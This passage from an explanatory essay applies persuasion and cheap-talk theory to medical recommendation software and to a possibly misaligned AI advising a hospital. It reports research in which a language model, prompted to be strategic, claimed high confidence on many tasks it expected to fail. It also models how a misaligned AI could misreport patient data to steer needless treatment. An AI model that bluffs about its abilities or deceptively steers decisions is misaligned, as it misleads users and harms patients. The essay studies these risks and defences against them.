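With the weak examination, the designer wants the doctor to treat even after a negative result, so it has to make the recommendation more reliable. The recommendation is then more reliable than it needs to be after a positive result, which is the source of the doctor's gain of 60. With the strong examination, to persuade the doctor to treat after a negative result, the designer could recommend treatment for only 90 patients who do not need it, for a total of 390 treatments. It gets 510 by not trying to persuade the doctor to treat patients with negative results. Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, likewise finds that expected payoffs do not always move in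 one direction as the receiver's private information becomes more precise.

However, free information cannot hurt a rational doctor who knows the algorithm's rule. So if an examination is good enough to justify treatment by itself, she does at least as well with the examination and the algorithm as she would with the examination alone.

The designer's best rule is less obvious when need varies by degree. In a second version of Guo and Shmaya's platform example, the customer has a private hint about the product, and better products are more likely to produce a favourable hint. The platform's best rule is to clearly endorse products around the 3/4 mark, which persuades every customer. It gives the very best products and some fairly poor ones the same vague message, which persuades only customers with a favourable hint. The best products don't need a clear endorsement because their customers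 are the most likely to have a favourable hint. Customers with an unfavourable hint still gain nothing on average, but the others keep a benefit from knowing something the platform does not, which economists call an information rent.

In a clinic, such software would print "treat" for patients near the threshold and "consider treatment" for both the clearest cases and some weak ones. Guo and Shmaya also show that, under their assumptions, the designer gains nothing by asking the receiver what she believes and tailoring the message to her answer.

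The designer may not know how good the doctor's own evidence is. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, show how a sender could find out by repeatedly varying what it reveals and watching whether the receiver acts. Each possible result of the receiver's private test makes her change her action at a different point, and the size of the change in her behaviour at that point shows how common that result is. Over *T* rounds, the sender's total loss compared with a sender who knew everything from the start grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4). The guaranteed average loss per round therefore halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold.

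A company that records which alerts doctors override would have some of the data it needs for this. It would also have to know which patients needed treatment, and the quality of the doctor's private evidence would have to stay the same throughout. Computing the final rule, the last step of the method, can take exponential time. Keeping the quality of one's evidence secret therefore gives some protection, but it may not last.

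### How much help a misaligned AI can give

A single yes-or-no decision might be an unusually bad case for the doctor. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies many such decisions at once. A human guesses *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and gets a point for each correct guess. Each bit could stand for whether a patient needs a particular treatment. The AI wants the human to guess 1 as often as possible. It sees all the bits and commits to a rule for what it reveals.

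Let *R*₀ be the number of correct guesses the human can expect from the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI uses a rule that is best for itself, the human can expect at most

(*n* + *R*₀) / 2

correct guesses. The advice therefore closes at most half of the gap between *R*₀ and a perfect score. Since the prior alone is enough to get at least half the bits right, the human gets at most 3/2 of *R*₀. This is a ceiling on the benefit, and the actual benefit may be zero. It is zero whenever the bits are independent, and also when there is only one bit, as in the treatment example.

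If a bit is 0, either the human is right or the AI gets the guess it wants, but not both; if a bit is 1, both succeed or both fail. Their combined expected score is therefore at most *n* plus the expected number of 1s. The AI can secure a large part of this total by drawing a second string of bits at random from the prior and showing the human both strings without saying which is real. Each is equally likely to be real, so the human is willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. The proof subtracts what the AI can secure this way from the maximum total to get the limit on the human's score.

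Correlation between the bits can help the human, because a message that makes a false 1 believable for one bit may reveal the true value of another. In an example with six bits, the advice raises the expected number of correct guesses from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of about 1.26. The largest possible ratio is between this and 1.5, but its exact value is not yet known. The model assumes that the human has no private evidence and that all mistakes are equally bad, so the limit of 1.5 does not apply directly to a hospital.

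### When is the rule really fixed and known?

Kamenica and Gentzkow consider commitment realistic where the law requires disclosure, where contracts or reputation hold people to a procedure, or where researchers must register a study in advance. Commitment also seems realistic for software, because the same code runs for every patient. But the vendor can update the code, and the doctor may never have learned the rule.

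Practice Fusion, a San Francisco health records software company, admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker to influence prescribing, as the US Department of Justice announced in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* in January 2020. The company had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the opioid maker's marketing department helped design it. According to the Justice Department, drug companies also chose the guidelines behind alerts and the criteria for showing them, and sometimes wrote the text. The designer had the same motive as in the model, but unlike in the model, a doctor who took such an alert for neutral guidance didn't know the rule or who had shaped it. She could have ended up worse off than with no alert.

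Regulation can supply some of the missing knowledge. Since January 2025, certified health-record software in the United States has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including who built it, who paid for it and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The list in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also includes the dates of any revisions, which would show a doctor that the tool's rule may have changed. In October 2026 the government decided to drop this "model card" requirement, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The stated aims of the new regulation, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), are to reduce burden and support innovation. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts.

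Requiring the software to show only true information would not prevent deception. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, note that an algorithm that only highlights facts from a patient's record can still deceive by leaving out the most relevant ones. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis, a rational receiver who knows which tests the sender ran draws the right conclusion when results are left out, but a doctor who takes the highlighted facts at face value does not.

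A hospital that cannot inspect the rule may still be able to count the recommendations. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask when counting is enough. If the vendor has promised to recommend treatment for 600 of every 1,000 patients, the hospital would notice if it flagged everyone, but the vendor could secretly change which patients it flags. A vendor that earns the same from every treatment has no reason to make that change, so counting is enough in that case.

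However, if patients who do not need the treatment are cheaper to treat, a vendor that shares in the savings would rather recommend it for 600 of them and for none of the 300 in need, which would leave the count unchanged. Lin and Liu show in a parallel example that a used-car dealer who would rather keep the good cars cannot credibly tell buyers anything useful. If a contract instead pays the vendor more when the treated patient needed treatment, swapping patients costs the vendor money, and the count is again enough to hold it to its rule.

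A binding commitment may benefit only the vendor. When the company in the earlier example could change its flags at will, it flagged everybody and the doctor treated nobody. With a binding, published rule, the company gets 600 treatments, but the doctor still gains nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would get the company more treatments, so a vendor might welcome a law that requires only publication.

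The doctor gains if somebody also restricts the rule. The settlement with Practice Fusion required an independent organisation to approve every sponsored alert before the company could use it. If such a reviewer required that at least two-thirds of the patients recommended for treatment need it, the designer in the example could include only 150 who do not. The doctor would then treat 450 patients and gain 150, half of what full disclosure would give her.

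## Trust and distrust when the recommender may be dishonest

A published rule offers protection only if someone can hold the company to it. If nobody can, the company sees what its algorithm found about each patient and then chooses what to display, with no penalty for a false message. Economists call this cheap talk. The doctor has no rule to rely on, so to interpret "treat" she has to work out which patients the company would give that label if she acted on it.

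A company that earns the same fee for every treatment gains from having every patient treated, so the doctor in the earlier example ignored its flags. Most advisers' interests differ less than that from their clients'. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed these intermediate cases and found that messages become less precise as the two sides' aims diverge, until they carry no information and a rational person ignores them.

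### Why disagreement makes advice vague

Suppose the best dose of a drug for a patient is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 mg. The software can work it out exactly, but the doctor cannot. She wants to give the best dose, while the company wants every patient to get 10 mg more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the dose given and the dose it prefers.

Printing exact doses would not work. If the doctor believed them, the company would print 60 for a patient who needs 50. She would learn to subtract 10, the company would start adding 20, and soon she could infer nothing about the right dose from the printed number.

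Two vague messages can still be credible: "low dose" for patients who need less than 30 mg and "high dose" for the rest. A doctor who trusts them gives 15 mg or 65 mg, the middle of each range. The company would like to exaggerate by 10 mg, but its only way to exaggerate is to say "high dose" instead of "low dose", which adds 50 mg. If a patient needs exactly 30 mg, the company wants the doctor to give 40 mg, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It therefore prefers 15 mg for anyone who needs less than 30 mg and 65 mg for anyone who needs more, so it has no reason to lie, even though nothing prevents it.

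| Extra dose the company wants | Most messages possible | Ranges (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 5 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 5 mg | 3 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 |
| 10 mg | 2 | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 mg or more | 1 | 0–100 |

The ranges widen towards the top because the company is always tempted to overstate how much a patient needs, so a claim that a patient needs a lot has to be vague to be credible. Even crude advice helps the doctor. Her average squared error is 308 with two messages, compared with 833 if she gives everyone 50 mg.

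An equilibrium with a single, meaningless message is possible at every level of disagreement, not only in the last row. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Neither side gains by taking the messages seriously if the other does not, so the two sides can be stuck there even when both would gain from the two-message equilibrium. The theory does not determine which equilibrium they will reach.

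Advice on whether to treat needs only two messages, so it can remain useful despite more disagreement between the company and the doctor. Suppose patients' probabilities of need are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the company would like to treat everyone above 20%. Patients it labels "treat" would then have an average probability of 60%. A doctor with a threshold of 50% should follow the label, although she would have preferred a stricter one, while a doctor with a threshold of 75% should ignore it.

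### A judge and an algorithm that keep adjusting

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, apply Crawford and Sobel's model to an algorithm that advises a judge or a loan manager. They begin with a person who responds to the algorithm's predictions in a fixed way and does not suspect manipulation. In one example, a loan manager reacts to an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. A designer who knows this can have the algorithm report 94% instead, so that the manager makes the decision the designer wants for an applicant with an 80% chance. Under fairly general conditions, the designer can learn how a person responds from past cases, even if the algorithm reported truthfully in all of them. A person who never adjusts can therefore lose all control of the decision.

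A judge who learns to correct for distorted reports is harder to steer. Suppose an algorithm estimates the chance that a defendant will appear for trial, and the judge is more lenient than its designer, so she acts as if the odds of appearing were twice as high as they are. If the algorithm honestly reports a 50% chance, she acts as if it were 67%. The designer responds by having the algorithm report 33%, which her doubling turns back into 50%. Once she works out that the reports have been lowered, she corrects for it and acts on 67% again. As this repeats, the algorithm reports 20%, then 11%, then 6% for the same defendant. In the limit, it reports zero for almost everyone and the judge is lenient towards anybody with a report above zero, so the reports carry almost no information.

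If the judge and the designer both foresee all this, they reach an equilibrium like the one in the dose example, except near probabilities of 0 and 100%, where they agree anyway. The algorithm reports only a range, and when they disagree extremely, it gives everyone the same report. Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm has perfect information and the judge has no evidence of her own, so information is lost only because the two sides want different things. A designer with a hidden agenda cannot control a judge who understands that agenda, but the judge also loses the detailed estimates that would have helped her.

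### An adviser of unknown honesty

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows exactly how the adviser's aims differ from her own. But a buyer of AI services may not know whether the supplier is honest or how good the product is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models both uncertainties together.

In their game, a user has one task in each of two rounds. She can do it herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to do it. The agent may fail, and it collects the fee either way. It privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. Able agents find more of their tasks easy. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever brings in the most fees over the two rounds. The user knows what share of agents are honest and what share are able, but not which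 kind she is dealing with. She learns whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates.

Delegation pays if the chance of success is high enough:

required chance = 1 - (effort saved - fee) / value of a finished task

If a finished task is worth 1, doing it herself costs 0.5, and the fee is 0.1, then the required chance is 0.6. This chance plays the same role as the doctor's treatment threshold.

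Suppose the agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and that 40% of tasks are easy for the average agent. If the user acts on high reports, every strategic agent will report high on every task. Whether she should act on them depends on how many of the high reports then come from hard tasks. Arghal and colleagues measure this with a trust index, which has a critical value:

trust index = share of tasks that are easy / share of tasks that are hard and held by a strategic agent

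critical value = (required chance - chance on a hard task) / (chance on an easy task - required chance)

Here the critical value is (0.6 - 0.3) / (0.9 - 0.6) = 1. The user gains as much by delegating an easy task as they lose by delegating a hard one, so the high reports must include at least one easy task for each hard one. If honesty and ability are unrelated, the index equals the odds that a task is easy, 0.4/0.6, divided by the share of agents who are strategic.

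| Per 1,000 tasks | Half of agents honest | A fifth of agents honest |
|---|---|---|
| High reports on easy tasks | 400 | 400 |
| High reports on hard tasks | 300 | 480 |
| Trust index | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Success rate after a high report | 64% | 57% |
| User's best response | Act on high reports | Ignore every report |

When half of agents are honest, the user delegates after a high report and does the task herself after a low one. She gains 30 per 1,000 tasks compared with doing everything herself. If all agents were honest, she would gain 120, so strategic agents remove three-quarters of the benefit.

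When only a fifth are honest, acting on high reports would leave her 24 worse off, so she does everything herself. The honest agents still send 80 truthful high reports, but she can't tell them from the others. The value of the reports falls steadily as honest agents become rarer, and reaches zero when a third of agents are honest. At that point she switches from acting on high reports to ignoring them all.

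Arghal and colleagues call the situation above the critical value "conditional trust" and the one below it "distrust". Their distrust is a best response to how agents behave, whereas other models treat distrust as a habit of mind. In Brown and Nadendla's (2020) *Framing Effects on Strategic Information Design under Receiver Distrust and Unknown State*, for example, the receiver mixes the sender's message with her own prior, using a weight that regret later adjusts.

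Blind trust, in which the user delegates whatever the agent reports, is also possible in part of the region of conditional trust. Suppose 60% of tasks are easy and half of agents are honest. If every strategic agent reported the opposite of the truth, half of all reports would be true and half false, so they would carry no information. The user would then put every task's chance of success at 66% and delegate them all. Strategic agents would have no reason to change their reports, because they would get the fee either way. But they would also have no particular reason to report backwards, so this equilibrium is less convincing than conditional trust. It also disappears if more than 60% of agents are honest, because a low report is then too good a sign of a hard task to ignore.

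### When strategic agents bluff

Arghal and colleagues prove that concern for reputation cannot keep strategic agents fully honest in the first round. Suppose every strategic agent reported truthfully. A high report would then always mean an easy task, and the user would blame any failure on bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 10% of the time. An agent with a hard task could therefore report high, collect the fee and lose no trust if it failed. A truthful low report would earn nothing and make the agent look less able, so an agent with a hard task would do better to bluff.

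The proof for the first round excludes some equilibria in which the user refuses to delegate in the last round even though delegating would benefit both sides. If such refusals are allowed, the agent can still report truthfully in equilibrium, but only when it would earn the same from either report.

How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. Suppose also, in the example, that a third of agents are able, and that able agents find 80% of tasks easy while the others find 20% easy. Half of agents are honest, so the index starts at 1.33. If every strategic agent bluffs, a success after a high report raises the index to 1.74, and a failure lowers it to 0.49, below the critical value. A bluff on a hard task fails 70% of the time, whereas a low report would be taken as proof that the agent is honest and would secure the next fee. So bluffing every time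 is worthwhile only if the agent values the current fee more than 0.7 times as much as the next one.

An agent that cares more about the future than that will bluff on some hard tasks but not all. If strategic agents never bluffed, the user would forgive failures, which would make bluffing safe, but if they always bluffed, a failure would end her trust. In the example, these effects balance when strategic agents bluff on 43% of hard tasks. That percentage depends on the user's beliefs about agents, not on the agent's patience.

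A better reputation can lead to more bluffing. If at least 89% of agents in the example are honest, the user still trusts the agent after a failure, so a strategic agent loses nothing by bluffing and does it on every hard task, however patient it is. In a narrow range of cases, which does not occur in this example, the user stops trusting the agent even after a success. The agent then bluffs every time only if it values the current fee more than the next one.

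A strategic agent might also claim low confidence on an easy task. This benefits the agent only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one, which requires strategic agents to outnumber honest ones and largely reverse the meaning of the reports. In one of the paper's examples, 15% of agents are honest and 86% of tasks are easy. Strategic agents report low on every easy task and high on 30% of hard ones. The user delegates five-sixths of the tasks with a low report and none of those with a high one. It seems unlikely that a vendor and its customers would arrive at such an arrangement, and the paper's experiments found almost no sign of it.

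### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, act as a strategic and able agent. They told the model the rules of the game, the fee, its true chance of success (85% or 15%) and the user's beliefs about agents, and instructed it to maximise its total payoff. They tested 25 combinations of beliefs with each of four weights on the current round, and repeated each case 20 times for easy tasks and 20 times for hard ones, for 4,000 trials in all. The user was a formula that applied Bayes' rule, so no people took part.

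The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete. Because it had been given its true chances, poor self-knowledge cannot explain the false claims. But the prompt also told it that it was strategic and that its signal need not match the truth. The experiment therefore shows how far the model will exploit an incentive that is spelled out for it, but gives little evidence of how often a deployed assistant would do the same unprompted. With four other wordings of the prompt, the 56% figure rose to between 62% and 86%.

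The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. When the current fee counted most and the user would have acted on high reports, the theory predicts a bluff every time, but the model bluffed 72% of the time. Its stated expectations account for much of the difference. When the user was certain to act on a high report, the model's average estimate of that chance was 68%. When its reputation was safe whatever happened, its estimate of the next fee was only 44% of the full amount. Because it underestimated the user's trust, it was more honest than it would have been with accurate expectations.

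A second experiment used real mathematics questions and left the model to judge its own chances. The researchers asked each question first outside the game and then inside it.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

Overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19. More than half of that increase came from a decline in answer quality that the researchers could not explain. The last row is more worrying for a user, because the model's confidence was only half as informative about which answers were right.

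The researchers estimated the harm from bluffing by combining the rates from the first experiment with the model of the user. A user who believes every report loses 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to honest agents. Of that loss, 71% arises because the reports no longer contain the information she needs, so being more sceptical cannot recover it. A user who knew how strategic agents report, and how common they are, would still lose about 48% of the possible gains.

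These figures depend partly on assumptions. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second, where two-thirds of the loss occurs. They also assumed that less able agents bluff as often as an able one, but in a smaller test the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when they told it it was less able.

A higher share of able agents reduces the damage but does not remove it. If every agent is strategic, a user who believes all reports does worse than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents are able. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of the possible gains. A user who knows how strategic agents report, but does not realise that more than 73% of agents are able, is so sceptical that she turns down good work and does worse than someone who believes everything.

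### What two rounds and two reports leave out

The rule that a user below the critical value ignores every report holds exactly only in the last round. In earlier rounds, she may act on some reports. In one of the paper's examples, the index is 6.5 and the critical value is 7, yet the user delegates five-sixths of the tasks with a high report in the first round. Strategic agents bluff on 93% of hard tasks in that round.

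The user also looks only one round ahead, so she never delegates a task just to find out how good the agent is. A hospital can do this with a trial period if it accepts some early failures. Once it has records from thousands of patients, it learns very little from a single failure, and a vendor has to worry more about its overall success rate than about any one case. Two rounds cannot represent such a relationship well, although the second is meant to stand for everything that comes later.

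Doctors can often observe more than the user in the game, who learns nothing about an agent that gets no work. Diagnostic software makes its prediction whether or not the doctor acts on it, and a tumour it classified as benign may later prove malignant. This weakens one motive for false low reports, which is to avoid being tested.

Allowing only high and low reports is less restrictive than it looks, because Crawford and Sobel's result suggests that a strategic agent would leave most of a finer scale unused. The mathematics experiment also suggests this, since the model could report any number from 0 to 1 but 56% of its reports in the game were exactly 1.

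The limits on what the user can do are more important for medicine. She has no evidence of her own about the task, and she cannot make the fee depend on success. She cannot limit what the agent knows before it reports, although doing so can be a defence. She also cannot check a report before acting on it, whereas a doctor often can, by ordering another test or reading the scan herself.

### When people can pay to check

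Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, study a platform whose recommendations consumers can check. The platform knows the quality of a risky product and earns more from selling it than from selling a safe one. Each consumer can pay to learn the risky product's quality before deciding, and checking costs some consumers much less than others.

The same argument applies to a drug company whose software recommends either its new drug or its standard one. Suppose the new drug is better for 600 of 1,000 patients and worse for the other 400, with a gain or loss of 1 in each case. The company earns 4 when a doctor prescribes the new drug and 1 when she prescribes the standard one. If she checks the recommendation and finds it false, she switches to a rival's product and the company earns nothing.

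Without a binding rule, the company keeps adding false recommendations as long as they earn more on average than honestly recommending the standard drug, which earns 1. A false recommendation earns 4 from a doctor who does not check and nothing from one who does, so the average earnings are equal when exactly a quarter of doctors accept without checking.

A doctor checks a recommendation if the effort of checking is less than the harm she expects from accepting it unchecked, which here equals the share of recommendations that are false. Suppose this effort is spread evenly across doctors from 0 to 0.4. For three-quarters of them to check, 30% of recommendations must be false, so the company recommends the new drug for all 600 patients who would benefit and for 257 who would not. If a new technology halves the effort for every doctor, the false share falls to 15% and the number of false recommendations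 to 106.

Gao and Ma prove more generally that when the recommender can't commit in advance to how it will recommend, making checking easier never increases false recommendations and never makes consumers worse off. They also find that, unless it recommends the risky product to everyone, the recommender earns exactly what it would have earned by telling the truth. The drug company makes 2,800 per 1,000 patients either way, but if it were honest and doctors stopped checking because they believed it, it would start to lie.

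Checking deters dishonest recommendations only because the company loses money when a doctor catches one. If the doctor then switched to the company's own standard drug, the company would still earn 1, so it would lose nothing by trying. It would then recommend the new drug for all 1,000 patients, however easy checking became.

With a binding rule, easier checking can have the opposite effect. In one of Gao and Ma's examples, 70% of consumers can check easily, while checking takes the other 30% twenty times as much effort on average. When checking takes everyone a fair amount of effort, the recommender keeps its standards high enough that many of the 70% accept its recommendations without checking. Once the effort falls below a certain point, the recommender no longer benefits from keeping their trust and switches to a rule that exploits the people who still do not check. False recommendations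 rise from 19% to 46% of all products, and consumers' welfare falls by 6%.

Even so, if the safe product is profitable and the risky one is worth buying on average, consumers are never worse off with the committed recommender than with the uncommitted one at the same checking cost. A recommender that can commit stops adding false recommendations while they are still profitable, because it takes into account that each extra one leads more people to check. A hospital should therefore still prefer a vendor with a fixed rule. But if it gives its doctors a quicker way to check that vendor's advice, it should also see whether the vendor's next rule is worse.

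## Limiting what an untrusted algorithm is told

Besides discounting an algorithm's reports or paying to check them, a hospital can limit what the algorithm sees in a patient's record in the first place. An algorithm that cannot tell patients apart cannot steer treatment to the wrong ones or the right ones. The hospital therefore has to weigh the good that an aligned AI would do with extra information against the harm that a misaligned one would do with it. The September 2025 version of *Friend or Foe*, by Fudenberg and Liang, analyses this choice for a designer who does not know whether its AI is aligned.

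In the paper's example, the designer is a hospital that knows from its records what share of each age group needs cardiac ablation, a treatment for irregular heart rhythms. The hospital picks further patient attributes to show the AI, such as diet, recent travel or the timing of past episodes. It knows how common each attribute is but not how the attribute relates to need. The AI has that information and reports the relationship to the hospital. As before, each treated patient brings a gain or a loss of 1, so the hospital treats everyone whose reported chance of need is at least 50%.

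The AI can lie about how an attribute relates to need, but its report has to agree with the hospital's records. If 30% of patients need the treatment, the rates it reports for patients with and without the attribute must average out to 30%, or the hospital will know the report is false.

The hospital judges each choice of attributes by its worst and best average payoffs per patient, written as a pair such as (-0.1, +0.1). In the worst case, the attributes relate to need in whatever way allows the most harm, and the AI exploits this. In the best case, the attributes are as useful as they could be, and the AI reports this truthfully. The hospital puts a weight *a* on the worst payoff and 1 - *a* on the best, and chooses the attributes with the highest weighted sum. The weight *a* can stand for the probability that the AI is misaligned.

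### When fewer than a third need treatment

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients need the treatment. If the hospital tells the AI nothing else about them, the AI can only repeat that 30% need it, and the hospital treats nobody. The pair is then (0, 0), which Fudenberg and Liang call the distrust point.

Suppose the hospital reveals an attribute that 100 of the patients have. If the AI reports that all 100 need treatment, the hospital treats them. The patients gain 100 at best, if the report is true, and lose 100 at worst, if none of them needs treatment, so the pair is (-0.1, +0.1). The AI cannot do more harm by getting the other 900 treated, because it would have to report that at least 450 of them need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 300 patients do.

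Isolating a share *q* of the patients therefore caps both the gain and the harm at *q*. This holds up to *q* = 30%, where an aligned AI could pick out exactly the patients in need. Fudenberg and Liang call the pair (-0.3, +0.3) the trust point. Isolating more than 30% makes both numbers worse. If 350 of 1,000 patients are isolated, the best case is 300 correct treatments and 50 needless ones, and the worst case is 350 needless ones.

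The weighted sum is -*aq* + (1 - *a*)*q* = *q*(1 - 2*a*). If *a* is below 1/2, the hospital should isolate the full 300, and if *a* is above 1/2, it should reveal nothing. A hospital with a firm limit on harm, such as 100 needless treatments, might stop in between, but one that weighs the two cases in fixed proportion has no reason to.

The 100 patients could also be split into several smaller clusters, each with its own label, as long as the other 900 stay in one pool. Dividing all 1,000 patients finely is dangerous. Suppose the hospital gives the AI ten labels that cover 100 patients each. A misaligned AI can report that half the patients under each of six labels need treatment, which matches the known total of 300. The hospital then treats those 600 patients, and in the worst case everyone in need is among the other 400. The best case is still +300, so the extra detail benefits only a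 misaligned AI. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, within a group, a simple two-way split does at least as well as any finer one. Real records divide patients much more finely, since five yes-or-no attributes already make 32 combinations.

### When 40% need it

The 900 patients in the pool were safe because need was too rare for the AI to claim that half of them needed treatment. This protection weakens as need becomes more common. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 patients need treatment, and the hospital reveals an attribute that 400 patients have. Even in the best case, where the attribute marks exactly the patients in need, a misaligned AI can report that the patients in need are among the other 600.

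| | Patients | Truly in need | Reported in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the attribute | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Without it | 600 | 0 | 400 (67%) |

The report matches the records, since both show 400 of the 1,000 patients needing treatment. The hospital treats the 600 patients without the attribute, none of whom needs treatment, and leaves the other 400 untreated. The trust point is now (-0.6, +0.4).

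The hospital can rule out this lie by isolating fewer patients. If it isolates just under 200, more than 800 remain, and to tell the lie the AI would have to claim that over 400 of them need treatment. The AI can then mislead the hospital only about the isolated patients. This is the hedge point, (-0.2, +0.2).

Isolating a number between 200 and 400 is a poor compromise. With 300 isolated, the best case is +300, but a dishonest algorithm can get the other 700 treated when perhaps only 100 of them are in need, which gives a loss of 500. Tossing a coin between the hedge and trust points also gives +300 on average in the best case, but loses only 400 in the worst.

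| | Patients isolated | Worst case | Best case | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | just under 200 | -0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 - 0.4*a* |
| Trust | 400 | -0.6 | +0.4 | 0.4 - *a* |

Trusting the AI is better than hedging when 0.4 - *a* is greater than 0.2 - 0.4*a*, or when *a* is below 1/3. Hedging is better than distrusting the AI when *a* is below 1/2. So the hospital should trust the AI up to a weight of 1/3, hedge between 1/3 and 1/2, and shut the AI out above 1/2.

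If a share *p* of patients needs treatment, and *p* is below one half, the hospital is safe from the larger lie as long as it isolates a share smaller than 1 - 2*p*. When *p* is below one third, this limit is higher than *p* itself, so it never restricts the hospital. When *p* is just above one third, the hospital loses little by hedging. If 340 out of 1,000 patients need treatment, it can isolate just under 320 instead of 340. This gives up 20 in the best case but cuts the worst-case loss from 660 to 320, which is worthwhile if the hospital gives the worst case a weight above about 6%.

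But the hedge depends on accurate records. Suppose that, in the group with 40% in need, the hospital knows only that the rate is between 38% and 42%. A misaligned AI could then claim that 420 patients need treatment and that all of them are among the 800 without the attribute. Because 420 is more than half of 800, the hospital would treat all 800. To be safe, it would have to isolate fewer than 160 patients.

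### Several groups of patients

A hospital usually has records for many groups, and the payoffs add up across groups, so it can choose the best point for each group separately. Fudenberg and Liang give the example of a hospital where 65% of patients in one group and 52% in another need treatment, while in every other group the share is below a third or above two-thirds.

When more than half of a group needs treatment, the hospital treats everyone by default and uses the AI to find patients to spare. In the 65% group, treating all 1,000 patients gains 650 - 350 = 300. At the hedge point, the AI can spare up to 300 patients. Sparing 300 raises the gain to 600 if none of them needs treatment and lowers it to zero if all of them do. In the 52% group, the AI can spare only 40 patients at the hedge point.

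| Per 1,000 patients | 65% in need | 52% in need |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust (worst, best) | +300, +300 | +40, +40 |
| Hedge (worst, best) | 0, +600 | 0, +80 |
| Trust (worst, best) | -350, +650 | -480, +520 |
| Weight at which to start hedging | 12.5% | 48% |
| Weight at which to shut the AI out | 50% | 50% |

As the hospital grows more cautious, it hedges first in the 65% group, where it gives up only 50 in the best case to avoid a loss of 350 in the worst. In the 52% group, it would give up 440 to avoid a loss of 480, because it can prevent the lie only by leaving the AI almost no influence. Among groups with between one-third and two-thirds in need, hedging therefore starts with those farthest from 50% and ends with those closest to it. The hospital fully trusts the AI in the remaining groups until the weight reaches 1/2, and then stops relying on it in every group at once.

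### Evidence that can only count in favour

So far the hospital has controlled how many patients the AI can single out. The hospital may also have some idea of how much an attribute could reveal. For example, a doctor might believe that some patterns of irregular heartbeat strongly suggest that a patient needs ablation, but that no pattern could rule it out. Fudenberg and Liang extend the model by letting the hospital choose attributes for which the probability of need stays between a floor and a ceiling, whatever the attribute's value.

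In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 patients need treatment. If the floor is 20% and there is no ceiling, the AI can single out at most 125 patients as certain to need treatment, because at least 20% of the other 875, or 175 patients, must also need it. In the best case, all 125 benefit, for a gain of 125. In the worst case, a misaligned AI picks the 125 patients with the lowest chance of need. Even they have a 20% chance, so 25 benefit and 100 do not, for a loss of 75.

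With the floor, a possible gain of 125 comes with a possible loss of only 75, whereas without it the two were equal. Using the AI is therefore worthwhile up to a weight of 62.5% instead of 50%, but the best case falls from 300 to 125. Adding a ceiling of 80% would undo the improvement, because the pair would become (-0.1, +0.1) and the possible gain and loss would be equal again.

When no more than a third of patients need treatment, Fudenberg and Liang find that the hospital should never set a ceiling below 100%. The best floor depends on the weight:

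floor = 1 - √((1 - *p*) / (2*a*))

With 30% of patients in need, the hospital should set no floor if the weight *a* is below 35%, and should reveal nothing if *a* is above 71%. Between those values, the best floor rises with *a* and is 20% when *a* is about 55%. With a floor, evidence can be decisive for treatment but never against it. This protects patients because a misaligned AI does the most damage by finding those who are certain not to benefit, and no attribute then identifies them.

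The hospital would have difficulty knowing the floor, because it is supposed to have no idea whether an attribute makes need more or less likely, yet be sure that no value of the attribute pushes the probability of need below 20%. Medical theory might sometimes justify this belief. Otherwise the hospital would need data on the attribute and patients' outcomes, and with enough data it could check the AI's report directly.

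### Fixing the number of treatments

In an April 2026 draft, Fudenberg and Liang gave the hospital a different way to limit the AI's influence. The hospital fixes the share of each group to treat, and the AI chooses which patients fill the quota instead of reporting probabilities. The June 2026 version keeps this design.

In the group with 40% in need, the hospital can set a quota of 400. A misaligned AI can still pick 400 patients who do not need treatment, but not all 600, so the pair is (-0.4, +0.4) instead of (-0.6, +0.4). The hedge point disappears, and relying on the AI is best for any weight below 1/2. Fudenberg and Liang show that a design with quotas never does worse than one in which the AI reports probabilities. They also find that a hospital that sets quotas and limits informativeness gains nothing more by controlling how common each attribute is. Isolating a small share of patients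 is therefore useful mainly to a hospital that cannot impose a quota.

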